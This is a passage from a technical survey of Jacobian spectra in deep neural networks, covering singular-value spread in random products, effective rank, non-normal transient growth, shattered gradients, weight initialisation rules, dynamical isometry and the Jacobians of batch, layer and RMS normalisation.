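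For fifty layers of width 1,000, V is 0.25. The median gain in a given direction is 0.94, and 90% of networks have a gain between about 0.6 and 1.4. At width 10, V is 25 and the formula gives a median squared gain of 4 × 10⁻⁶. The approximation is poor for layers this narrow, and summing the exact mean logarithms gives about 2 × 10⁻⁷. In about 5% of these narrow networks, all ten neurons in some layer are off at the given input, so the Jacobian is exactly zero.

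These results also show a limit of the infinite-width theory behind χ, which cannot describe how the typical gain depends on the ratio of depth to width. If the width grows while the depth stays fixed, V goes to zero and the gain in any fixed direction approaches one, but the typical gain goes to zero if the depth grows at a fixed width.

### A few directions take over

Widening a network removes the random variation in its gain along any one direction chosen in advance, but the gain still differs between directions. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated all the singular values of very wide networks at χ = 1. With independent, normally distributed weights and ReLU, the squared singular values average one, but after L layers their variance is 2L and the largest is about 2eL, where e ≈ 2.718. At 50 layers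 the largest squared singular value is about 272, so the gain in the worst direction is about 16. They also studied when a network can have all its singular values close to one, a condition known as dynamical isometry.

For large M, each squared singular value of a product of M matrices behaves like e^(2Mλ), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent for that singular value. This is Oseledets's theorem, as stated in *Recent exact and asymptotic results for products of independent random matrices* (2015). The ratio between two singular values therefore grows exponentially with M, even if their exponents differ only slightly. Akemann, Burda and Kieburg (2014) found in *Universal distribution of Lyapunov exponents for products of Ginibre matrices* that, for long products of complex Gaussian matrices, the measured value of each exponent follows a bell curve.

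The distribution of the exponents is known for large matrices. Hanin and Jiang (2025), in *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices*, multiply N random n-by-n matrices with independent entries of variance 1/n, and raise each singular value of the product to the power 2/N. When N and n are both large, the resulting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the ratio of N to n. Half of the singular values are therefore below about (1/2)^(N/2). With 50 matrices, that is 3 × 10⁻⁸, and roughly three quarters of the singular values are below a thousandth. The largest is nearly 12, by Pennington and colleagues' formula for networks without an activation function. The mean squared gain is still one because a small fraction of directions have large gains.

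Switched-off ReLU neurons make a layer's matrix non-invertible, a case the classical theorems usually exclude. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, extended the theorems to products with random on-off gates and found that the top exponents are all different. The ratio of each top singular value to the next larger one therefore goes to zero with depth. By their formula, neighbouring top exponents differ by about 1/n in a network of large width n with half its neurons on. At width 1,000, the gain in one direction takes about 1,000 layers to grow by a factor of 2.7 relative to the next. After fifty layers, a network of that width still has many strong directions, while one of width 10 has practically one.

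Once a few directions dominate, further layers hardly change which ones they are. If the product of the layers' derivatives stretches a sphere of input changes into a needle, adding another moderate distortion at the input leaves the needle roughly the same. Almost any small input change then moves the output along the same few lines. Haas and colleagues also trained a ten-layer network on MNIST with its on-off pattern held fixed, and its singular values split into a cluster of large values and a cluster of small ones. Fixing the pattern makes the network linear, so this result is only suggestive for ordinary networks.

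Philipp and colleagues warn that designs without exploding gradients can squeeze inputs together, again because each layer's singular values are unequal. The mean squared gain depends on the quadratic mean of the singular values, while the change in volume of a small cloud of inputs depends on their geometric mean, which is lower unless all the values are equal. Holding the quadratic mean at one therefore makes the cloud lose volume at every layer. Raising the weights enough to keep the volume constant makes the gradients explode.

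### Effective rank

The ordinary rank of a matrix counts its nonzero singular values, however small. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a count that gives weak directions less weight. Divide each singular value σₖ by the sum of all of them to get shares pₖ, and then compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. The result is 1 if a single direction has all the gain, and equals the ordinary rank if all nonzero singular values are the same. Multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant doesn't change the result.

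Later papers use the name for other quantities. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* computes the shares from squared singular values, which gives more weight to the largest ones, and uses this version to get its figure of about seven for the whole of Llama 3.1 8B. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square, without using entropy. *MSign* (2026) calls the same ratio the stable rank. If the sum of squares stays fixed while the stable rank falls from 100 to 4, the spectral norm, which is the worst-direction gain, grows fivefold.

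The differences are large even for a simple matrix, here one with a singular value of 10 and ten singular values of 1.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 11 |
| Effective rank, plain singular values (Roy and Vetterli) | 6.3 |
| Effective rank, squared singular values (*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*) | 1.7 |
| Sum of squares over largest square (Balduzzi and colleagues; *MSign*) | 1.1 |

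A reader who compares effective ranks across papers therefore has to check the formula first.

### Non-normal matrices and temporary growth

Eigenvalues below one in size guarantee that repeated multiplication by a matrix eventually shrinks every vector. They don't guarantee that it shrinks them at the start. Take

```
A = | 0.9   2   |
    | 0     0.7 |
```

with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.7. Repeated multiplication by A changes the length of the vector (0, 1) as follows.

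| Multiplications | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 2.12 | 3.24 | 4.23 | 3.20 | 1.21 | 0.05 |

The eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (10, −1), which point in almost the same direction. The vector (0, 1) equals (10, 0) minus (10, −1), a small difference between two long vectors. The part with eigenvalue 0.7 fades faster, so after a few steps it no longer cancels the other part, and the vector grows. It shrinks again once the other part has faded too. This rise before the decay is called transient amplification. A normal matrix, whose eigenvectors are perpendicular, can't produce it, because its spectral norm equals the size of its largest eigenvalue. The spectral norm of A is 2.29, which is larger than either of its eigenvalues.

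When the matrix differs from layer to layer, the growth can persist. A 2-by-2 matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 2 in the upper right corner has only zero eigenvalues, and so does one whose only nonzero entry is a 2 in the lower left. Their product has an eigenvalue of 4, so alternating the two can make a change grow fourfold every two layers.

A common measure of non-normality is Henrici's departure. It takes the sum of the squared entries, subtracts the sum of the squared eigenvalue magnitudes, divides by the first sum and takes the square root. It is 0 for a normal matrix and 0.87 for A. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* tests what non-normality contributes in trained language models. It rotates each layer Jacobian into triangular form, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal as in A, and rescales only the entries above the diagonal. Increasing these entries from zero to their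 trained size raised the overall size of the product of the Jacobians by several orders of magnitude, although every layer's eigenvalues stayed the same. The experiment multiplied fixed matrices and did not run the altered models.

### Shattered gradients

Gradients of a reasonable size can still be of little use for training if they change erratically from one input to the next. Balduzzi and colleagues call such gradients shattered. They built untrained ReLU networks with one input, one output and 200 neurons per hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the last.

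The explanation writes the derivative as a sum over paths through the network, as Hochreiter's analysis does. With ReLU, a path contributes only if every neuron on it is on. With random weights, the products for two different paths are uncorrelated, so the derivatives at two inputs are correlated only through paths that are on for both. Suppose that each input switches on half of the neurons in every layer, and that a quarter are on for both. Each layer then halves the fraction of active paths that the two inputs share, so the correlation after L layers is 1/2ᴸ. After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001, even though the variance of the derivatives has stayed at one, with no explosion or vanishing.

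The result assumes that a quarter of the neurons are on for both inputs, as if each input switched neurons on by independent coin flips. This is not true of very close inputs in the early layers. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the assumption held on average in networks with batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales each neuron's sums over a group of inputs. Without batch normalisation, the share of neurons that were on for both inputs rose with depth, and many neurons in deep layers were on for every input or for none. The exponential rate therefore doesn't carry over to plain ReLU networks. The result also describes networks at the start of training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease later.

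Gradient descent usually averages the gradients of many inputs, and unrelated gradients largely cancel. In convolutional networks on CIFAR10, the average gradient over a group of images shrank relative to its spread as depth increased, much faster in plain networks than in networks with skip connections. A Jacobian measured at one input describes the output's sensitivity only over the distance where the linear approximation holds, which is very short in a shattered network.

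To test whether shattering harms training, Balduzzi and colleagues designed a "looks linear" initialisation. Each layer passes on both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the next layer initially multiplies the first by W and the second by −W. The result is Wx, so the network is linear, with the same derivative everywhere, until training breaks the symmetry between the two sets of weights. At 198 layers, ordinary ReLU networks ended below the 40% accuracy of a linear model on CIFAR10, while networks with the new initialisation did about as well as networks with skip connections. However, the new networks also started with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector they multiply and so keep the singular values from spreading. The experiment therefore doesn't show which of the two changes made the deep networks trainable.

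## Choosing the initial weights

The standard rules for drawing a network's starting weights set only their variance, so that signals keep their size on average as they pass forward and backward through the layers. In some networks, orthogonal initialisation keeps the gain close to one for signals in every direction, not just on average.

### The Glorot rule

A common heuristic was to draw each weight uniformly from the range −1/√n to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. This gives the weights a variance of 1/(3n). *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) showed that this variance is too small for deep networks and derived a replacement.

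They assume an activation function like tanh and sums small enough that its slope is about one. Let the layer have n_in inputs and n_out neurons, and let the weights be independent with mean zero and variance σ². Each sum adds up n_in terms, and the mean square of each term is σ² times the mean square of an input. The activations therefore keep their size if

n_in σ² = 1.

On the way back, each input collects signals from n_out neurons, so the backward signal keeps its size if

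n_out σ² = 1.

No variance satisfies both conditions unless the layer has as many neurons as inputs. Glorot and Bengio's compromise is

σ² = 2 / (n_in + n_out).

With the old heuristic, nσ² is 1/3, so each layer reduces the mean square of the activations to a third of its previous value, leaving 0.4% of the original after five layers.

Glorot and Bengio compared the two rules in networks with five hidden layers. These are the test errors with tanh:

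| Images | Old heuristic | Glorot rule |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated shapes | 27.15% | 15.60% |
| MNIST | 1.76% | 1.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.9% | 52.92% |
| Small ImageNet photographs | 70.58% | 68.57% |

The benefit depended on the activation function. With softsign, an S-shaped curve that flattens more slowly than tanh, the error on the shapes fell only from 16.27% to 16.06%.

They also measured the singular values of the layer Jacobians before training, which averaged about 0.8 with the new rule and 0.5 with the old one. An average somewhat below one is expected even when the rule works, because the singular values are unequal. In a large square random matrix whose squared singular values average one, the singular values themselves average 0.85.

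### The factor of 2 for ReLU

ReLU breaks the assumption of a slope near one. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, therefore repeated the calculation. With random weights and no biases, the sums are spread symmetrically around zero. ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and these account for half of the mean square. To make up for the loss, the variance of the weights must double:

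σ² = 2 / n_in.

The backward pass loses half of its mean square too, as the calculation of χ showed, and the matching condition is σ² = 2/n_out.

Kaiming He and colleagues point out that either condition is enough by itself. If every layer uses a weight variance of 2/n_in, each layer multiplies the mean squared backward signal by n_out/n_in. In the product over all layers, the intermediate widths cancel, leaving the ratio of the last width to the first. A network that widens from 64 to 512 neurons therefore multiplies the mean squared backward signal by 8, however deep it is.

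Glorot and Bengio's compromise lacks this cancellation. In a tanh network whose widths alternate between 100 and 400, it multiplies the mean square by 0.4 in one layer and 1.6 in the next, in both the forward and backward passes, so each pair of layers reduces it by 36%. The loss is negligible if the width changes gradually.

He and colleagues compared their rule with a variance of 1/n_in, the forward version of Glorot's condition, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With ReLU, the smaller variance halves the signal's mean square at every layer, so the signal's root mean square is about 2,000 times smaller than with He's rule after 22 layers and 33,000 times smaller after 30. Both 22-layer networks learned, though the one with He's rule started improving earlier. At 30 layers, the network with the smaller variance didn't learn at all.

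The rule did not make the networks more accurate. At 14 layers, the two variances gave error rates of 33.82% and 33.90%. The 30-layer network, which could be trained only with He's rule, had an error rate of 38.56%, worse than either 14-layer network.

### Orthogonal weights and dynamical isometry

Both rules control only the mean squared gain, which can stay at one while changes in most directions shrink to almost nothing. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) proposed a stricter condition called dynamical isometry, which requires as many singular values of the input-output Jacobian as possible to be close to one. If all of them are, the network nearly preserves the lengths of small input changes and the angles between them, and the backward pass does the same for gradients.

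In a linear network, orthogonal weights keep the size of the gradient exactly the same from layer to layer. They satisfy WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so all its singular values are one at any depth.

A simplified case shows why this speeds up learning. Suppose one direction passes through L layers without mixing with the others, and every layer multiplies it by the same gain a. Its overall gain is u = aᴸ. If the task requires an overall gain of s, and the loss is half of (s − u)², gradient descent changes each layer's gain at a rate of (s − u)aᴸ⁻¹. Because all L layers change together, u changes at a rate of

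L u^(2−2/L) (s − u).

The factor L speeds up learning in deep networks, but the largest stable step size shrinks as 1/L, so the two effects cancel. The remaining factor is close to u² in a deep network, so for the same shortfall s − u, a direction that starts with a gain of 0.001 at first learns about a million times more slowly than one that starts with a gain of one. Independent random weights give most directions a tiny gain. They also mix the directions, so the formula describes them only approximately.

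Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on MNIST, using the best step size for each depth. The number of training steps needed grew with depth when the initial weights were independent and scaled to preserve the average gain, but not when they were orthogonal. The difference was modest at about six layers, a common depth at the time.

### Why ReLU networks can't reach isometry

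With ReLU, orthogonal weights fail to keep the singular values of even the first layer's Jacobian at one. Criticality requires scaling the orthogonal matrix by √2. The switched-off neurons then remove half of the directions, so half of the layer's singular values are 0 and the other half are √2, which gives a mean square of one. The next layer removes a different half, and the singular values of the combined Jacobian spread further apart.

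Pennington and colleagues calculated how it grows for activation functions whose slope is always 0 or 1. Let p be the share of neurons with slope 1. With critically scaled orthogonal weights and L layers, the largest squared singular value is about

e (L − ½) (1 − p)/p,

as long as p is no higher than 1 − 1/L. For ReLU, p is always one half. At 50 layers the largest gain is about 12, not much better than the 16 of Gaussian weights.

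The hard tanh, a straight line cut off at −1 and 1, has slope 1 for every sum between those values. The designer can therefore raise p by keeping the sums small, which requires a weight scale σ_w just above 1 and very small biases. The table shows the effect in wide networks with 200 layers.

| Activation function | Typical size of the sums | Share with slope 1 | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | any | 50% | 23 |
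| Hard tanh | 0.61 | 90% | 7.8 |
| Hard tanh | 0.36 | 99.5% | 1.65 |
| Hard tanh | 0.26 | 99.99% | 1.01 |

Ordinary tanh works similarly, because its slope is close to one for small sums. Gaussian weights can't achieve isometry with either function, because the largest gain of their product grows with depth even if every slope is one.

Pennington and colleagues tested the theory with 200-layer networks on CIFAR-10, choosing the best step size for each. All had a mean squared gain of one. Orthogonal weights worked much better than Gaussian ones for tanh with small sums, but made little difference for ReLU or for tanh with larger sums. The tanh networks closest to isometry learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks, under four versions of gradient descent. Comparing orthogonal with Gaussian weights isolates the effect of isometry better than comparing activation functions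 alone would, because orthogonality helped only where the theory predicted it could.

Two later papers show how easily a network can miss isometry. *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network* (2025) gives a rule for networks with sine activations that keeps the normalised largest singular value near one at any depth, but the networks don't reach full isometry. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) notes that even when the mean gain per layer approaches one, the whole Jacobian can still shrink as a power of the depth. We can calculate this power for wide tanh networks with σ_w = 1 and no biases. The mean squared gain of layer l is about 1 − 1/l, so the product over L layers falls roughly as 1/L, far more slowly than exponential decay.

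### Ten thousand layers without architectural aids

*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) applies the approach to convolutional networks, which use the same small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position of an image. In these networks, a mean gain of one doesn't preserve all the information. If the random weights have the same variance across the kernel, each layer blends neighbouring positions, and differences between parts of the image fade with depth.

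Delta-Orthogonal initialisation sets all weights in a convolutional kernel to zero except those at its centre, which form a random orthogonal matrix. Each position of the image therefore passes through the layers separately at the start, and any mixing between positions has to develop during training.

Xiao and colleagues trained tanh networks of 1,250 to 10,000 layers this way, without residual connections, batch normalisation or a gradual reduction of the step size. The 10,000-layer network reached a test accuracy of 99% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, and the number of passes through the data did not depend on depth. The first layers shrank the images to about 8 by 8 positions to save computation, which limited accuracy. A 50-layer network without this shrinking reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10.

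Another experiment tested the effect of orthogonality separately from that of the correct average. It compared 4,000-layer networks with the same weight variance. The network with Gaussian weights was still below 60% accuracy on MNIST after 90,000 training steps, while the one with orthogonal weights reached 95% after 10,000.

Xiao and colleagues report that the extra depth didn't improve test accuracy, which stops rising somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers. When the kernels were orthogonal and the variance was spread evenly, networks with thousands of layers fitted the training images perfectly, but their test accuracy fell as depth increased, to about 70% on CIFAR-10 at 2,048 layers.

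### The price of a slope near one

These networks approach isometry by keeping the inputs to the activation function within its nearly linear range, but a network with an exactly linear activation function computes only a single matrix. Glorot and Bengio had already warned that overly linear neurons compute nothing interesting. If a smooth network has inputs and outputs of the same dimension and its Jacobian is orthogonal at every input, it can only rotate, reflect and shift its inputs.

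An activation function with folds can avoid this. The absolute value has slope 1 or −1, so with orthogonal weights it gives singular values of exactly one at any depth, except at the folds. But it sends many inputs to the same output.

Depth reduces the conflict, because many slightly nonlinear layers can together form a strongly nonlinear function. In the hard-tanh network with 99.5% of its slopes at one, a random path through all 200 layers has about a 63% chance of passing through at least one neuron whose slope is zero. Training can also move the neurons' input sums onto the curved parts of the activation function later, even if the network starts near isometry. In Pennington and colleagues' tests, networks learned fastest and had the highest test accuracy when these sums started small but not vanishingly small. Residual networks can start near isometry more simply, if the outputs of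 their residual branches start close to zero.

### Sparse and dependent weights

Designers sometimes prune a network, setting many of its weights to zero to save computation, or start from weights that are not independent. Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theory to both cases for fully connected ReLU networks. They aim only to keep the spectral norm of the Jacobian from growing or shrinking exponentially with depth, which is a weaker goal than isometry. They prove that, under certain conditions, the ratio between this norm and that of an ordinary critically initialised network tends to one as the width goes to infinity at a fixed depth.

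For pruning, the main condition is to rescale the surviving weights so that the mean square of all entries, including zeros, is again 2/n. The right factor depends on which weights survive. If a random 10% survive, they account for 10% of the original mean square, and the factor is 3.16. If the largest 10% survive, they account for about 44%, and the factor is about 1.51. Using 3.16 in that case would roughly double the norm at each layer, increasing it by a factor of about 10¹⁶ over fifty layers.

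For random pruning, the proof also requires the share of weights kept to be at least on the order of (log n)⁹/n. Taken literally, this exceeds one for every practical width, so the theorem guarantees little about real networks. Dadoun and colleagues expect the true limit to be much less strict. In their experiments at width 256, rescaling kept the norm stable until they removed 99% of the weights, and it made pruned networks considerably easier to train. *Sparser, Better, Deeper, Stronger* (2024) reports that earlier studies also improved the performance of sparse networks by bringing their weights closer to orthogonal.

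For dependent Gaussian weights, the theorem requires correlations well below n^(−3/2)/log n, which is about 0.00004 at width 256. Correlations this small matter because there are so many weights. Dadoun and colleagues tested networks in which all the weights in a layer share a small random component. At width 256, a correlation of 0.004 typically adds a matrix with a gain of about 1.4 along a single direction, which is half the spectral norm of the independent part. With correlations of 0.00006 or less, the Jacobian's norm stayed close to its value for independent weights up to about 40 layers.

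The theorem doesn't cover the case where depth and width grow together, or trained weights, which may depend strongly on each other and on the data.

### Once training starts

The variance calculations assume that the weights are independent of the activations, which is no longer true after the first update. In Glorot and Bengio's tanh networks with the old heuristic, the backward signal at first shrank as it moved toward the input, but this trend reversed very quickly during learning. The weight gradients began at similar sizes in all layers and then became less equal, more so with the old heuristic than with the new rule.

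Saxe and colleagues analyse linear networks whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the layers are wide enough, training ends with a Jacobian equal to the matrix of correlations between the inputs and the desired outputs, so its singular values depend on the data whatever the starting weights were. Orthogonal initialisation affects how fast such a network learns, but it can't keep the singular values at one if the task requires other values.

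According to the growth formula, directions that are already strong grow faster. For networks with a fixed on-off pattern, Haas and colleagues argue that once depth has separated the singular values and the dominant directions have settled, each singular value evolves almost independently of the others.

The evidence for nonlinear networks is empirical. Pennington and colleagues tracked the singular values of orthogonal tanh networks during training and found that isometry persisted for some time, and persisted best in the networks that learned fastest.

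*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) examined diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. As the models memorised more of their data during training, the Jacobian at intermediate noise levels became more concentrated on one direction. In the later versions of the models, the spectrum was more even again at low noise levels. A network with fixed weights can therefore have a nearly one-directional Jacobian at some inputs and a broader one at others.

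## Normalisation layers

A normalisation layer rescales the activations to a standard size on every pass through the network, so it controls their size throughout training. Careful initialisation does so only until training changes the weights. The normalisation layer's Jacobian also multiplies those of the other layers, and it can enlarge small changes as well as shrink them.

### Three formulas

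Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed normalising each neuron over the mini-batch, the group of inputs that a program processes together in one training step. If x is a neuron's weighted sum at one input, batch normalisation replaces it with

y = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that neuron's sums over the mini-batch. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, which let it choose another scale and centre, or even undo the normalisation.

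Layer normalisation uses the same formula, but takes the mean and variance over all the neurons in a layer at a single input. RMSNorm leaves out the centring and divides by the root-mean-square size of the n activations:

y = x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n).

A learned gain for each neuron usually follows.

| | Averages over | Statistics | In use after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | one neuron, all inputs in the mini-batch | mean and variance | fixed values, estimated during training |
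| Layer normalisation | all neurons, one input | mean and variance | computed afresh for each input |
| RMSNorm | all neurons, one input | mean square | computed afresh for each input |

The last column matters for sensitivity. After training, batch normalisation only multiplies each neuron's sum by a fixed number and adds a constant, so its gain is the same at every input, while the gain of the other two depends on the input.

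### The Jacobian of RMSNorm

Write r for RMS(x) and leave out the learned gains. Since r² is the sum of the squares divided by n, the derivative of r with respect to xⱼ is xⱼ/(nr). The quotient rule then gives

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = δᵢⱼ/r − xᵢxⱼ/(nr³),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Because nr² is the squared length of x, we can take out a factor of 1/r. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, write the result as

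J = (1/r) (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²),

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The matrix xxᵀ/‖x‖² is the projection onto x: it keeps the part of a change that points along x and removes the rest. Subtracting it from the identity does the opposite. RMSNorm therefore erases any change along x and multiplies every perpendicular change by 1/r. One singular value is 0, and the other n − 1 are all 1/r.

The input x = (1, 7) has a root-mean-square size of 5, so the output is (0.2, 1.4). Adding the change (0.07, −0.01), which is perpendicular to x, moves the output to about (0.214, 1.398), a gain of 0.2. At (10, 70) the output is again (0.2, 1.4), but the same change moves it only to about (0.2014, 1.3998).

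| x | Size r | Output | Gain along x | Gain across x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.7) | 0.5 | (0.2, 1.4) | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 7) | 5 | (0.2, 1.4) | 0 | 0.2 |
| (10, 70) | 50 | (0.2, 1.4) | 0 | 0.02 |

If earlier layers have enlarged the activations and a disturbance by the same factor, RMSNorm cancels that factor. If the activations are small, RMSNorm enlarges the disturbance, but ε limits the gain to 1/√ε, which is about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵.

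This amplification increases the absolute size of a change but not its size relative to the activations. The output always has size one, so a change perpendicular to x that is 1% of x's size is still a 1% change in the output. The absolute gain matters when a disturbance doesn't shrink along with the activations, such as fixed-size noise.

### Layer normalisation and spread

Layer normalisation first subtracts the mean, so its gain depends on the spread s of the activations (their standard deviation) instead of their size. Without the learned gains and ε, its Jacobian is

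J = (1/s) (I − 11ᵀ/n − x̂x̂ᵀ/n),

where 1 is the vector of ones and x̂ the normalised output. It erases two directions: adding the same amount to every neuron, and stretching the activations away from their mean.

| x | Size | Largest gain of RMSNorm | Spread | Largest gain of layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 2.16 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| (10, 20, 30) | 21.6 | 0.046 | 8.2 | 0.12 |
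| (101, 102, 103) | 102 | 0.0098 | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The last vector is large but its spread is small, so the two layers treat changes to it very differently.

The inverse relation need not hold for larger parts of a network, because they also contain other kinds of layers. Buehlmaier (2026) tested it on whole transformer blocks in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*. A transformer, the standard design for language models, represents each piece of text, or token, as a vector. Each block mixes information between tokens and then processes each token separately. A looped transformer applies the same block repeatedly and feeds in the original input again each time. In these models, both steps of the block begin with layer normalisation.

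Buehlmaier started from a state that the loop leaves unchanged, shrank it by factors of up to about 300, and computed the spectral norm of the Jacobian of the block's update. The norm ranged from 0.24 to 981, about three and a half orders of magnitude. Across that range, the gain of the whole block was roughly 3 divided by the smallest spread of any token, with the product of the norm and that spread staying between 2.2 and 4.2.

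In that test, the input fed into the loop shrank too. When the input instead kept its natural spread of about 0.8, the sum of the state and the input could not shrink much further, and the gain levelled off near 4. But the gain reached 38,000 for a state constructed to cancel the input almost exactly, so this ceiling isn't guaranteed.

A disturbance added to a strongly shrunken state grew up to 147-fold over the next eight passes, although every disturbed run eventually returned to its original resting state. The blocks had random weights and only 32 numbers per token, and Buehlmaier found no evidence that training pushes a model towards such small spreads. The measurements show how the gain depends on spread, but not how often the gain is high in large models.

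### Standard activations, steep derivatives

A layer whose inputs and outputs both have a standard size need not have a gain of about one, although Ioffe and Szegedy conjectured something similar for batch normalisation. Suppose the normalised activations of two successive layers are uncorrelated with variance one, and the map between them is a matrix J. The covariance matrix of the outputs is then JJᵀ, which must equal the identity, so all singular values of J are one. Ioffe and Szegedy noted that real layers aren't linear, but still expected batch normalisation to improve the propagation of gradients.

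The linearity is essential. Let x follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let y = √2 sin(10x). Then y also has mean 0 and variance 1, so batch normalisation would not change it, yet its root-mean-square slope is 10. The variance measures how far apart the outputs of different inputs lie, not how fast the output changes around one input, so a function that oscillates rapidly can have steep slopes within a modest range.

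### Explosion at every weight scale

Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, showed that gradients explode exponentially with depth in wide, fully connected random networks with batch normalisation and no residual connections. Changing the variance of the weights can't prevent this, because batch normalisation divides out any factor that multiplies them.

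For ReLU and large mini-batches, the squared gradient grows by

π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.467

per layer. A short calculation shows where the number comes from. After batch normalisation, a neuron's sums follow a bell curve with variance 1. As in networks without normalisation, ReLU halves the mean square of a small change. Its outputs also have a mean square of 0.5, but part of this comes from their mean, which is about 0.40 and contributes 0.16. Deep in the network, different inputs are nearly unrelated except for this common part, and the next batch normalisation subtracts it. That leaves a variance of 0.34 between inputs. Restoring the variance to 1 multiplies all mean squares by 2.93, so the small change ends up with 0.5 × 2.93 = 1.467 times its original mean square. The weight matrix in between scales both quantities equally and drops out.

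The length of the gradient therefore grows by a factor of 1.21 per layer, or about 14,000 over 50 layers. It grows faster with smaller mini-batches. According to Yang and colleagues' formula, the squared length grows by a factor of 1.52 per layer for mini-batches of 32 and 1.79 for mini-batches of 8.

Other activation functions differ only in degree. When the sums follow a bell curve, the mean squared slope of a function is never smaller than the variance of its outputs, and the two are equal only for a straight line. The same calculation applies to RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract a mean over the mini-batch. For wide random layers that normalise the sums before the activation function, it gives these factors:

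| Activation function | Batch normalisation, large mini-batches | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.47 | 1 |
| tanh | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| None (linear) | 1 | 1 |

Normalisation layers keep the activations the same size while the derivatives grow, so relative changes grow as fast as absolute ones. This makes the growth more of a concern than in ReLU networks with large weights, where it is harmless because the activations grow along with the derivatives. The measurements of Philipp and colleagues fit this explanation, since three of the four designs with exploding relative sensitivity contained normalisation layers.

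This growth also occurs outside training. If we freeze the means and variances of the untrained ReLU network, as a program does after training, the mean squared gain from input to output still grows by a factor of about 1.467 per layer.

During training, batch normalisation also makes each output depend on the other inputs in the mini-batch. Yang and colleagues passed two mini-batches of 64 points, identical except for one slightly shifted point, through a linear network with batch normalisation. The mini-batches grew steadily less alike with depth.

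### Where training fails

To test whether the explosion limits training, Yang and colleagues trained ReLU networks of width 384 on MNIST, with many combinations of depth and mini-batch size. Networks deeper than about 50 layers did not train, whatever the mini-batch size. Nearly the same combinations were trainable on CIFAR10 and with RMSProp, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. In theory, the squared gradient grows by a factor of e every 2.6 layers when mini-batches are large. The boundary between trainable and untrainable networks was at roughly 16 times that distance, or about 42 layers.

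More surprisingly, networks of 10 to 50 layers did train, even though their derivatives exploded severely at the start. A rule that Ioffe and Szegedy derived explains why. Multiplying a layer's weights by a number *a* changes neither the output of the following batch normalisation nor the derivative of that output with respect to the layer's input, but it divides the derivative with respect to the weights by *a*.

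The first training step changes the weights of the low layers drastically because their gradients are enormous. A step 100 times as long as the weight vector makes the weights about 100 times larger and their next gradient about 100 times smaller. Yang and colleagues observed this reduction in the gradients after a single step. In very deep networks the reduction went too far, and the gradients of the lowest layers became so small relative to the weights that these layers almost stopped changing.

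The explosion weakens if the network starts out nearly linear. Yang and colleagues did this by reducing γ in tanh networks, or by raising β in ReLU networks so that most sums were positive. Both changes made deeper networks trainable. Raising ε to about 1, far above its usual value, also worked, because the layer then only partly restores the variance.

In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023) found an exception to gradient explosion. Their network has random orthogonal weights, no activation function, and a simplified batch normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean. If the mini-batch has as many inputs as the layers have neurons, and no input is a weighted sum of the others, the expected logarithm of the gradient's length has a bound that doesn't depend on depth.

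The bound grows with the fifth power of the width, so it is numerically very loose. The experiments by Meterez and colleagues are more informative. Gradients did not explode for ordinary mini-batches of CIFAR10 images, but did when the mini-batch contained repeated images. They also avoided explosion in some nonlinear networks by making the activation functions closer to linear, but did not prove this result.

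### Competing explanations of the benefit

Batch normalisation clearly speeds up training at moderate depth. Ioffe and Szegedy added it to Inception, a convolutional network, and trained the resulting networks on ImageNet. The last two networks in the table also had other changes, such as the removal of dropout.

| Network | Learning rate (initial step size) | Steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Highest accuracy |
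|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalisation | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalisation and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With batch normalisation and other changes | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

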